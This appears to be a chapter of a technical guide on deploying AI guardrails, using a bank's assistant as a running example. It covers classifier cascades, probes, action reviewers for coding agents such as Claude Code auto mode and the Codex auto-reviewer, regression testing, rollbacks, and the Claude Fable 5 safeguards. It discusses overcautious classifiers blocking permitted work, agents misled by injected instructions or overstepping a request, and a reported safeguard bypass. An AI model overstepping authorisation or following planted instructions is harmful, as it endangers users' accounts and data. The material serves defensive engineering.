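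Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives measurements from a real cascade. In auto mode, the coding tool runs commands without asking the user each time, and a classifier decides which ones to block. A fast check answers yes or no without reasoning and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model judges the action again, this time with careful reasoning. The two checks use almost the same prompt, so the second can reuse most of the first's processing of it.

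| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real ones) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real ones) | Data-theft attempts missed (1,000 generated ones) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The careful check removes about 95% of the false positives but raises the share of real dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. The test included only 52 such actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 30%. The results seem to support Anthropic's view that auto mode is a large improvement for people who would otherwise run the tool with no checks, and possibly worse for those who carefully approve each action.

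### Anthropic's classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's filters against requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons show that better engineering can reduce the cost of a guardrail. In January 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers* introduced a system with one classifier for the user's input and another for the answer as it streamed. An early prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. Anthropic then expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model.

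The improved version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 more refusals. It also added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the main model. A company could accept that increase for its most dangerous subjects, but few would want to repeat it for every new policy.

For the successor, Cunningham and colleagues made three changes. The first was to replace the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. This helps the bank because "Yes, that would be a good choice" is harmless after a question about card designs but breaks Rule 3 after a question about gold. The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the older pair, because a larger model now had to monitor the answer.

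Next they added a cascade, in which a classifier about a third the size of the main one screened everything and passed about 10% on to the main one. The small classifier accounted for about 77% of the total compute, so making the main one more efficient would have saved little more.

They then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. As a language model writes, it computes many internal numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results into a score. This takes very little extra computing, because the main model has already produced the activations. For one open model from Google, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

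In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to an external classifier. For those exchanges, the software combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. The table compares the older design with each step.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious failures found per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
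| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.019 (13 failures) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 (2) | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.009 (5) | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.005 (1) | 0.050% |

A serious failure is an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of eight test questions. The cost reduction is clearly very large, although part of it came from newer models and better software rather than the cascade. The evidence on protection is weaker because, with one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts, the true rate could be more than five times as high, and so higher than the rate measured for the older design.

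Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the added computation at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but those two figures come from different systems and different samples of traffic. In the paper's own comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and the two intermediate systems had slightly lower refusal rates than the final one.

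The 0.05% figure comes from a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, that didn't block anyone. In other tests, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, which is another reason to measure affected groups separately.

The bank could copy the cascade but probably not the probe. If it rents its main model from another company, it receives only the text of the answer, not the activations the probe reads. A small classifier would have to do the screening instead, and its cost would limit the saving.

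### How small errors accumulate

When any one flag is enough to block a message, several checks together can block many more harmless messages than any one of them would alone. If five independent checks each wrongly flag 2% of harmless messages, 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%, pass all five and the other 9.6% are blocked. In a cascade, one flag is not enough to block a message, so this calculation doesn't apply.

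False alarms also accumulate over an agent's steps. If an agent takes 200 steps and a check has an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly stopping each one, about 18% of tasks will have at least one false alarm (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). At the 0.4% rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode, about 55% of tasks with 200 checked actions would have at least one.

Errors in streaming checks add up over the course of an answer. *NExT-Guard* (2026) compares streaming guardrails by counting a text as unsafe if the guardrail triggers at any point, so each token is another chance for a false positive. Qwen3Guard makes isolated false positives rarer by requiring two flagged tokens in a row. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens, so that only consistent evidence leads to a flag.

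These calculations assume that the checks' errors are independent, which they seldom are. If all five checks wrongly flag the same harmless messages, they stop only 2% of harmless messages. If their errors never overlap, they stop 10%, so the 9.6% calculated for independent errors is close to the worst case.

When a check's errors are correlated, its false alarms on an agent's work cluster in certain tasks. If the check wrongly flags 0.1% of steps, a 200-step task has 0.2 false alarms on average. With independent errors, about 18% of tasks would have false alarms, usually one each, but with clustering the same average could come from 2% of tasks with ten each. Someone whose tasks often fall in that 2%, such as a developer who constantly changes server settings, would find the product close to unusable, even though fewer tasks are affected overall.

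Correlated errors also remove much of the benefit of using several checks. Five checks that each miss 10% of forbidden messages let through only one in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they all miss the same messages. Two classifiers trained on the same data are likely to miss the same messages, so a team gains more from checks that work in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of their probe and an external classifier were less correlated than those of two external classifiers. Combining the probe with a small classifier also protected better than combining the two classifiers, and cost less.

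In a cascade, correlation has the opposite effect on misses. If the expensive check would have missed the same requests as the cheap one, running the cheap check first adds no misses. But the expensive check may do worse than usual on harmless messages that the cheap check flags, because those are the confusing ones. The bank should therefore measure the whole cascade on one set of messages instead of multiplying the error rates of the individual checks.

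How much each false alarm disrupts the work matters as much as the number of false alarms. When auto mode blocks an action, Anthropic has the agent look for a safer way to continue instead of ending the session, so most false alarms lead to a single retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the tool stops and asks the user, or ends the process if no user is present. Three unrelated false alarms in a row would be extremely rare at a rate of 0.4%, but an agent that retries nearly the same action will probably trigger the same mistake.

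### Judging what an agent does

In a chat, a filter mostly checks what the user typed and what the model wrote. An agent also reads web pages, files and the results of its own commands, and any of these can cause a flag. Suppose a customer uploads an email and asks the bank's assistant whether it is genuine. If the email contains hidden instructions to the assistant, the filter should flag them, but the customer has done nothing wrong. The bank's logs should record which text caused each flag, so that nobody restricts her account because of something a fraudster wrote.

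In auto mode, Anthropic scans such material before the agent reads it. If the text looks like an attempt to take control of the agent, the software adds a warning and passes both on to it. For the customer with the suspicious email, a warning would work much better than a block, because the assistant needs to read the email to answer her question.

The proposed action needs a separate check that considers more than whether the wording looks dangerous. Deleting a file is fine if the user asked for it, but it can do serious harm if the agent chose the wrong file. Anthropic describes an agent that was asked to "cancel my job", found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, even though the job could have belonged to someone else.

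Auto mode's classifier therefore compares each action with what the user has authorised. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. This prevents the agent from justifying a bad action to the classifier, and it keeps hidden instructions in a file from reaching the classifier directly. But this also means the classifier can't check whether the agent found a job number in a real record or made it up.

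Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other combinations of inputs. It performed worse when it also received the agent's explanations and the material the agent had read. When it received only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

In most of the remaining misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but treated a vague request, or earlier approval of a similar action, as consent. At the bank, "pay my electricity bill" authorises a payment to the company the customer normally pays, not to whatever account number appears in a letter she uploaded. Both payments would pass a balance check, so the software also has to compare the recipient with her saved payees.

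In its guidance for agents that carry out authorised security tests, OpenAI recommends that the software compare each sensitive tool call with a written scope before running it. The check should cover the target, the action and its details, the identity making the call and the permitted time. A separate reviewer, either a program or a person, should receive the exact action and only the context needed to judge it. The reviewer refuses anything outside the scope and pauses unclear or high-risk actions for a human to decide. Separate limits on files, networks and accounts still apply if the reviewer makes a mistake.

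The bank already has most of what it needs for such a scope. A customer's instruction could become a short record with the payee, a maximum amount and an expiry time, and ordinary code could then check every transfer against it. Code can't reliably turn an unclear instruction into that record, so the assistant should show the record to the customer for approval before moving any money.

When one agent hands a task to another, the second agent sees the first one's instructions as a user's request, so everything in them seems authorised, even if the user never asked for it. Anthropic checks the task at the handover, while it can still compare the task with the user's original request. It also reviews the second agent's actions when the results come back, in case something that agent read has misled it.

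Checking every step this way would be slow, so auto mode skips the check for actions that can do little harm. It doesn't run the classifier when the assistant reads or searches files, or when it makes edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says the remaining checks may slightly increase cost and delay. The bank could let the assistant look up opening hours without a check and run its slowest check only on transfers to new payees.

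If a product instead asks the user to approve every action, people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of them. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a research company gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers caught it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no real projects to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was promoting the feature. Even so, the gap is large enough that a product shouldn't rely on frequent approval prompts as its main protection. Prompts are more likely to work if they appear rarely and only for serious actions.

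### When the guardrail itself fails

A guardrail can crash, respond too late or return no verdict, as one gpt-oss model sometimes did in the retrieval study. The product must then either let the message through (fail open) or stop it (fail closed).

Suppose a guardrail is running 99.9% of the time, so it is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. On the service with a million messages a day, about 30,000 messages arrive during that time, and about 30 of them are forbidden. If the service fails open, it lets all 30 through, instead of the one or two that a working filter would miss. If it fails closed, it turns away nearly 30,000 permitted messages.

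Failing open looks reasonable for general questions about accounts, especially since the main model's trained refusals still work. The bank should fail closed for transfers, as OpenAI advises for sensitive security actions, because a single forbidden transfer could empty an account.

A product that fails closed will be down more often as a team adds checks. If a message needs verdicts from five independent services and each works 99.9% of the time, all five are available only about 99.5% of the time, so the product would be down for about 3.6 hours a month.

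A cascade leaves some choices between the two extremes. If the expensive check fails, the cheap one still works, and the bank can hold only the 5% of messages that the cheap check flags. If the cheap check fails, sending every message to the expensive one could overload it within seconds, so a word list may be a better temporary substitute.

If the product fails open when the guardrail times out, an attacker who discovers that very long messages cause timeouts can bypass the filter at will. The bank should therefore distinguish a timeout on one strange message from an outage that affects everybody, and refuse the strange message even where it would normally fail open.

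The code also has to apply the setting correctly. Arcjet has a commercial tool that checks agents' actions, and developers can set it to deny a tool call when it can't return a result. The tool's documentation, *OpenAI Agents agent guard*, warns them not to signal a denial by raising a program error, because OpenAI's kit may then halt the whole run or absorb the error. The bank's team should switch off each guardrail in a test system and try a transfer, to confirm that no money moves.

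## Keeping guardrails working when models and policies change

A filter that passes its tests works with the software, customers and attackers the bank has at the time. All of these change, often without anyone at the bank touching the filter. The table gives an example of how each kind of change can break a check that used to work.

| What changes | How a working check can fail |
|---|---|
| Main model | The new model refuses less than the old one did, so more forbidden answers reach the output check |
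| Guard model | The new classifier gives the same messages higher scores, so the old threshold blocks too many |
| Prompts | A sentence added to stop one kind of fraud also changes the judge's verdicts on ordinary transfers |
| Policy | The bank decides to allow a kind of question, but the filter still follows the old rule |
| Users | The bank opens accounts for teenagers, whose slang is missing from the training data |
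| Attacks | Someone publishes a jailbreak that gets a low score from the classifier |
| Cloud platforms | One platform receives an update days before another, so the same message gets different verdicts |

### An old threshold on a new classifier

In the example of the service with a million messages a day, the filter wrongly flags 1% of permitted messages, or 9,990 a day. If the team installs a new classifier that wrongly flags 3% of permitted messages at the same threshold of 0.5, wrong flags rise to 29,970 a day.

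Keeping the old threshold can block permitted messages even when the new classifier is better. The old classifier might have given 0.45 to "What is a bond fund?" and 0.40 to "What do people my age invest in?", scoring the permitted question higher than the forbidden one. The new classifier gives them 0.60 and 0.90, which is the right order. A threshold of 0.75 would separate them, but the old threshold of 0.5 blocks both. The team should therefore choose the threshold again, using labelled messages, whenever it changes the classifier.

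An LLM judge that returns only a verdict has no threshold, but its prompt raises the same problem. OpenAI found that changing a code-review model's instructions, from reporting only critical faults to reporting as much as possible, changed how many real bugs it found and how many of its comments were spurious. A newer model, with better tools and access to the whole code repository, did better on both measures. Code review differs from policy enforcement, but a prompt that makes one model suitably strict could easily make its successor too strict or too lenient.

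Changing the main model can also let more forbidden answers through, even if the output filter is unchanged. Suppose the model refuses 90% of forbidden requests and the filter misses 10% of the forbidden answers the model gives. If the two kinds of error are independent, 1% of forbidden requests succeed. The bank then fine-tunes the model on call-centre transcripts to improve its tone. Fine-tuning can weaken trained refusals even when the new examples are harmless. If the model now refuses only 60% of forbidden requests, 4% succeed. A test of the filter alone would show no change, so the bank has to test the model and filter together.

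### The Codex reviewer that OpenAI rolled back

A change to a prompt caused problems in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in July 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit files and run commands freely. When an action would go outside the sandbox, a second agent can approve or deny it in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes this reviewer and how OpenAI tested it. In the paper's example from internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions needed a review, and the reviewer denied seven.

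OpenAI tested how often the reviewer wrongly denied or wrongly approved actions. The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of actions that OpenAI's staff had approved. It denied 90.3% of artificial dangerous cases in which the agent overstepped its task, and 99.3% of those involving three kinds of prompt injection. OpenAI's staff also used the reviewer in their daily work.

These tests did not prevent a later version from failing. In release notes dated 13 July 2026, OpenAI said that version 0.144.2 of Codex's command-line program restored the reviewer's earlier policy, request format and tool behaviour "after rolling back a prompting regression" (quoted in Vaughan, *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*). Vaughan traces the fault to version 0.144.0, which Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.144.0* (2026) confirms came out on 9 July. If he is right about the version, users had the faulty reviewer for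 four days.

Only Vaughan's blog describes the reviewer's mistakes. He says it mistook sending code to the user's own private repository for data theft, publishing a software package for an attack on other people's software, and routine replacement of passwords and keys for stealing them. These mistakes are plausible, because each harmless action looks much like the harmful one. He also lists many complaints about Codex's cyber classifier, but that is a separate safeguard that examines conversations, so we can't use those complaints to tell how many people the faulty reviewer affected.

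An average can hide a fault like this. If sending code to a private repository made up 0.5% of reviewed actions and the reviewer began to deny all of them, the approval rate would fall only from 99.1% to about 98.6%, but the tool would no longer work for a developer trying to save the day's work. An agent whose whole task is to send the code has no safer alternative to try, and OpenAI's Codex tells the main agent not to look for a way around a denial. Codex also ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

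Vaughan is right that no set of tests can guarantee that a new prompt is better than the old one. But if his description is accurate, a test with one ordinary upload to a private repository could have caught this fault before release.

### When users can't tell what changed

A week after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, a subscriber noticed that Codex was slower and felt different. In a forum post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), the subscriber shared a log from 12 February in which the older GPT-5.2 had produced the reply. The subscriber later wrote that the switch had happened again, even after they verified their identity with OpenAI.

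Other users blamed such cases on a bug, since fixed, that had flagged people by mistake. OpenAI says on its help page that it was still calibrating its classifiers, but it doesn't describe a bug, so the evidence for one is second-hand. Users would have had no way to tell a bug from a badly chosen threshold or a correct flag.

The bank can avoid some of this confusion by logging both the model it requested and the model that replied, and sending an alert when they differ. They may differ for reasons unrelated to safety. On 20 July 2026, for example, GitHub automatically rerouted requests for GPT-5.3-Codex because its supplier was returning errors (GitHub, 2026). A bank that also reroutes requests automatically should test its filter on the backup model's answers before it needs the backup.

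Frequent software updates make it harder to know which version a test covered. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists nine versions of the command-line program between 27 October and 18 November. The last changed how the program selects the reviewer, how it reuses the reviewer's history and how much room it reserves for some command results. It also fixed a bug in which changing permissions could remove existing sandbox restrictions. Another version changed a default setting only for customers on Google's cloud.

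OpenAI also warns that the cybersecurity safeguards in its API differ from those in Codex, so a team that has tested its prompts in one shouldn't assume the same results in the other. Even the same program can behave differently from one installation to another. Vaughan, in *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*, describes stricter default permissions for OpenAI's cyber model that depended on an unrelated setting, so they didn't apply in some employer-managed installations until OpenAI removed that dependency in August 2026. The bank should run a short version of its tests on every platform and configuration it uses, and repeat them after each update to that platform.

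### Version numbers and regression tests

The first precaution is to give every part of the guardrail a version number and record these numbers with each verdict. A log entry at the bank might contain "policy 14, prompt 31, classifier 6, threshold 0.5", followed by the exact version of the main model and the platform. If complaints begin on a Tuesday, an engineer can see what changed just before. Where a supplier offers dated versions of a model, the bank should request a specific date, because the supplier may later assign a general name to a different model.

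Before each release, the team runs a regression test, a fixed set of cases that shows whether something that worked has stopped working:

1. Store each message exactly as the check receives it, with the correct verdict, the rule that decides it and the version of the policy.
2. Run the old and new versions of the guardrail on every case, both forbidden and harmless.
3. Read the cases on which the two versions disagree.
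4. Cancel the release if the new version gets any case wrong on a short list of essential ones, such as a customer reporting a stolen card.
5. For the other cases, compare how many the new version fixed with how many it broke.

The last comparison can reveal a problem that is easy to miss in the overall error rates. Suppose the new version blocks 9 harmless cases that the old one passed, and passes 1 that the old one blocked. On 1,000 harmless cases, the false positive rate has risen by only 0.8 percentage points. But if the two versions were equally strict, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. Ten tosses split 9 to 1 or more unevenly only about 2% of the time, so the new version is probably stricter.

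An LLM judge may give different verdicts on the same message even when nothing has changed. The team should therefore run the old version twice on the same messages and count how many verdicts differ. If eight differ between those two runs, ten differences between the old and new versions are weak evidence of a real change.

When a policy changes, some stored verdicts become wrong. If the bank decides to let the assistant publish statistics on what people invest in, "What do people my age invest in?" changes from forbidden to permitted, and a correct filter will fail the old test. The rule number stored with each case lets the team find the cases that may need new labels. The team should relabel these cases before looking at the new filter's verdicts, because otherwise it will be tempted to change a label whenever the filter's verdict differs from it.

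OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) includes a test of this type, which compares the new model with GPT-5.2-Thinking on cases that earlier models handled badly. A set of past failures is good for checking whether old problems have returned, but it can't measure how often ordinary users will encounter problems. It can also make a new model look better than it is. If the cases are ones the old model got wrong, a new model that is equally good overall will probably do better on them because it makes different mistakes.

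### Test sets that grow with the prompt

Someone has to keep adding to the set, and teams in a hurry often don't. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) reports hour-long interviews with five practitioners about how they develop products such as banking chatbots and summaries of call-centre conversations. One had spent two months only adjusting prompts. Another's team had considered an embedding-based filter but put its guardrails in the system prompt, because the filter would have added delay and a prompt was quicker to change after a new attack.

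Teams often kept their test cases as a list in a shared document. One team had three developers type in about 100 queries over an hour or two and kept the prompt if the results looked good. This would usually expose a serious fault but could miss a smaller one. If a new prompt wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages, there is about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that 100 random harmless queries will all get through. At another company, people could review the outputs properly only about once a month.

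Five interviews can't establish how common these habits are, but they show why a test set falls behind. Changing a prompt takes seconds, while writing and labelling good cases takes hours. Lee and Kahng therefore built a tool that adds cases to the test set as part of editing the prompt. Their example is a bank's chatbot that should answer only financial questions:

1. A language model reads the current prompt and writes messages that the prompt may handle badly. One asks how to manage a credit score while applying for jobs, and the chatbot refuses because it takes this for a question about employment.
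2. The developer marks the refusal as wrong and gives a reason, such as that the bank should answer questions about credit scores whatever else they mention. The tool suggests two reasons, and the developer can choose one or write another.
3. The tool writes three similar messages to check whether the same fault occurs again. The developer labels these too, and narrows the reason if it doesn't fit them.
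4. The tool proposes a new line for the prompt, which the developer can accept, edit or reject.
5. All the new cases join the test set, and the tool runs the new prompt on the whole set. A language model makes a first assessment of each answer, using the developer's earlier labels as examples, and the developer can correct it.

The third step seems the most valuable because it discourages developers from writing a rule that fixes only one message. If a guardrail returns only "block" or "allow", the bank can skip the language model in the fifth step and compare each verdict with the stored label. Rerunning the set can be fast. The tool evaluated 50 examples in 3.4 seconds when running 20 requests at a time.

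Lee and Kahng tested whether the first step finds real faults by simulating four content moderators with fixed rules. One, for instance, rejected all profanity, while another allowed harsh language but rejected threats. Of the messages the tool wrote, 63.5% exposed a decision that was wrong under the relevant moderator's rules. The share was 49.7% when they asked a model directly for messages that would cause failures, and 3.1% when they asked for typical messages.

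They also report that 91.7% of the tool's messages caused a failure under at least one moderator's rules, compared with 67.7% of those from the simple request for failures. They take this as a sign that the messages fall in grey areas where reasonable policies differ. That doesn't quite follow, because the figure also includes messages that fail under all four sets of rules.

In a further study, 16 people used either this workflow or a simpler one. With the full workflow, they wrote more specific prompts, built larger test sets and were more satisfied, and the model's behaviour matched their intentions better. These results are encouraging, but a lab study can't show whether a team would maintain its test set for a year or whether the cases would still be useful after the model changed.

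Using the growing set to measure progress is also risky, because the developer edits the prompt to fix those cases. The score should rise even if the prompt gets no better at handling new messages. Most of the cases are deliberately difficult, too, so the score is a poor guide to performance on ordinary traffic. The bank should keep a separate random sample of customer messages that nobody uses when editing the prompt.

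### Silent trials and gradual releases

After a new filter passes the stored tests, the team can run it beside the old one. Both check every live message, but only the old filter's result takes effect. At a million messages a day, the jump from 9,990 wrong flags to 29,970 would be obvious within hours, before it affected any customers.

Staff can start by labeling 200 messages that only the new filter flags and 200 that only the old one flags, to estimate what the bank would gain and lose by switching. They also need to sample messages that both filters pass, because both may miss the same violations.

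A silent trial costs more than a stored test because the bank pays for two filters. It also can't show how people react to a new verdict. After a refusal, customers rephrase their question and agents try another route. One of the October updates to Codex, for example, added suggested safer requests that a user can select after a block. A feature like that changes the messages the filter receives next, so recordings of earlier traffic can't show its effect.

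The bank should therefore release the new filter gradually, perhaps to 1% of customers for a day, then 10%, then everyone. It should assign each customer to one version of the filter instead of choosing a version for each message. Otherwise the same question might pass in the morning and fail in the afternoon, and an attacker could resend a message until it reached the weaker filter.

The first stage has enough traffic to reveal a rise in false positives, but not a rise in misses. It receives 1% of the traffic, or 10,000 messages a day, of which about 10 are forbidden. The old filter would flag about 109 messages, and chance would seldom change that number by more than about 30. A new filter that wrongly flags 3% of permitted messages would flag about 309, a clear increase. But if it wrongly flags the usual 1% and catches only half of the forbidden messages, it would flag about 105, which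 is too close to 109 to distinguish from chance.

### Why a steady flag rate can hide misses

After release, an alarm on the share of messages flagged is easy to run because it needs no labels. It should go off when the share falls as well as when it rises, since a filter that has stopped working produces no flags. The team should also track the rate for each rule, language, platform and version. Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI monitors how often Codex asks for a review, how often the reviewer approves or denies an action, how much delay it adds, which commands it frequently flags and how often users override it.

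Overrides are a useful sign of false positives, but people who get a forbidden answer rarely report it. Suppose a new jailbreak spreads among the large service's users, and the share of forbidden messages its filter catches falls from 95% to 50%.

| Messages per day | Before the jailbreak | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden and caught | 950 | 500 |
| Forbidden and missed | 50 | 500 |
| Permitted but flagged | 9,990 | 9,990 |
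| Total flags | 10,940 | 10,490 |

Misses have risen tenfold, while total flags have fallen by about 4%, which could be normal daily variation. If false positives rose by 450 at the same time, the total wouldn't change. Most flags were false positives to begin with, so the total mainly reflects how the filter treats permitted messages.

To notice the change, the team has to look at the messages themselves. Reading a random sample of those that passed is slow, because even after the jailbreak only about one in 2,000 is forbidden. A slower but more accurate judge can narrow the search. If it checks 20,000 passed messages overnight, catches 90% of the forbidden ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, staff have about 209 messages to read. About nine of those are forbidden, compared with about one on a normal night.

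Staff can also check a sample of the flags. In this example, the share of correct flags falls from 8.7% to 4.8%, so a sample of 500 would contain about 24 correct flags instead of 43. This check takes little work, but the result is ambiguous because the share also falls when fewer people send forbidden messages. To find out which has happened, the bank can send known forbidden messages through the live system every day, including the latest reported jailbreaks. None of these methods will reliably find an attack that nobody has reported and that the judge also misses.

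### Rolling back

When an alarm is real, the quickest fix is usually to roll back to the previous version. The bank should decide beforehand what triggers a rollback, such as twice the usual number of flags for an hour, and who can order one overnight.

To roll back a guardrail, a team needs the complete old version. OpenAI restored the Codex reviewer's request format and tool behaviour along with its policy. An old prompt may not work with requests in a new format. The bank would likewise have to restore the old classifier's threshold. It also needs access to the old models, so it should finish testing a replacement well before the supplier withdraws the old model.

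Where the guardrail runs affects how quickly a rollback reaches everyone. OpenAI released its fix as an update to a program on users' computers, so anyone who didn't install it presumably kept the faulty reviewer. The bank runs its filter on its own servers, so it can switch every customer back at once.

A rollback can also undo a security fix. If the bank changed its prompt to stop a new jailbreak, restoring the old prompt lets the jailbreak through again. A temporary blocklist entry could stop the jailbreak's exact wording, but it won't catch a paraphrase. For transfers, the bank might require staff to approve each unusual payment until the repaired version is ready. Before trying the release again, the team should add the messages that the first release got wrong to the regression test.

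## A documented case: the classifiers on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters it knew would block many harmless requests. Over the next five months it tightened the filters once and loosened them three times. Anthropic explained its reasons in unusual detail, though most of the figures come from its own tests.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches with broad classifiers |
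| 10–11 June | Anthropic drops hidden safeguards on AI development in favour of visible ones |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends the model after a US government order |
| 1 July | The model returns with a stricter cyber classifier |
| 6 August | Anthropic installs a rewritten biology classifier |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 launches with looser cyber rules |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 launches with fewer blocks in both fields |

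### A launch with a wide margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on the same day. They are one model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems, and made Fable 5 available to everyone. Fable 5 had classifiers for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice.

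Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In biology and chemistry, it chose to send most requests to Opus 4.8. One reason was a test in which Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Mythos-class models, which Anthropic had not trained for the task, did better than specialised protein models. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

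The cyber classifiers had a much larger safety margin than in any earlier launch, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A wide margin lets fewer harmful requests through. It also limits the damage from a weak jailbreak, which may unlock only requests inside the margin. Suppose the bank's filter for Rule 3 also blocked general questions about how gold funds work. A customer who fooled it slightly would get an explanation of gold funds but no recommendation to buy one.

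Users soon ran into the margin in ordinary work. A developer writing for WaveSpeedAI, an AI vendor, saw the cyber classifier flag two harmless requests that were only loosely related to security. An anonymous biologist complained in a guest post for Cremieux, *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, that the launch safeguards blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that users also reported sessions stopping mid-task.

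Anthropic calls such blocks false positives, but many followed directly from its decision to block nearly all biology. Helping the student with a coursework question required changing the rules, because more training under the same rules would not have prevented the block.

The 5% average also tells a biologist very little, because it can hide constant blocks for a few users.

### Safeguards that users could not see

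Fable 5 had a fourth group of safeguards, for requests about developing the most advanced language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted the system card's description of these safeguards on 10 June. They would make Fable 5 less effective on such requests, without switching to another model or showing a notice.

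After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and promised that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as cybersecurity and biology requests do. In an explanation that Willison reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and so release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

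An attacker who sees a notice learns at once that a particular wording has failed, and can change a few words, try again and gradually find the boundary. To withstand this, a developer either improves the classifier or blocks a wider band of requests around the forbidden ones, which causes more false positives. If attackers can't tell whether a safeguard has triggered, they learn much less from each attempt, and the developer can manage with a narrower band.

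This is an advantage, but it makes the claim of few false positives very hard to check. Someone who gets a poor answer without a notice has no reason to report a false positive, so the developer doesn't get the complaints that would reveal its mistakes. The user may also build on the poor answer. With a visible fallback, an engineer at least knows to check the work or try another model.

### The suspension and the stricter classifier

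On 12 June the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Tom's Hardware reports that the ban included Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A bank using Fable 5 would have needed another model that day and a guardrail already tested with that model.

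The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had allowed only routine defensive work within the safety margin.

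Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure measures only how well the classifier stops that technique, not how well it would stop a different one. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company did not publish the size of the increase.

By Anthropic's account, programmers put up with more false positives so that Anthropic could close a gap that had exposed no unique capability. The government's order probably explains this better than the risk from the bypass, since Anthropic could not restore the model until the government lifted the controls. Anthropic says researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned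 the next day.

### What outside testers measured

The fallbacks also made the model hard to test. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes what happened when several organisations tried to test it in June. The table compares their results with Anthropic's figure for ordinary use.

| What people asked Fable 5 to do | Share refused or sent to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|
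| Ordinary sessions, by Anthropic's early data | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index | About 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions | 9% of questions |
| Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for agents | About 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, the pair scored 93.18% and placed second. When Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and placed 94th.

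Fable 5's correct answers count in both scores, so the difference of 37.6 percentage points comes entirely from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 got right. Fable 5 therefore refused at least 37.6% of the questions, and more if Opus 4.8 got any of the refused ones wrong. On the questions it did answer, Fable 5 was right at least 89% of the time. The low score reflects the classifiers and is a misleading measure of scientific knowledge.

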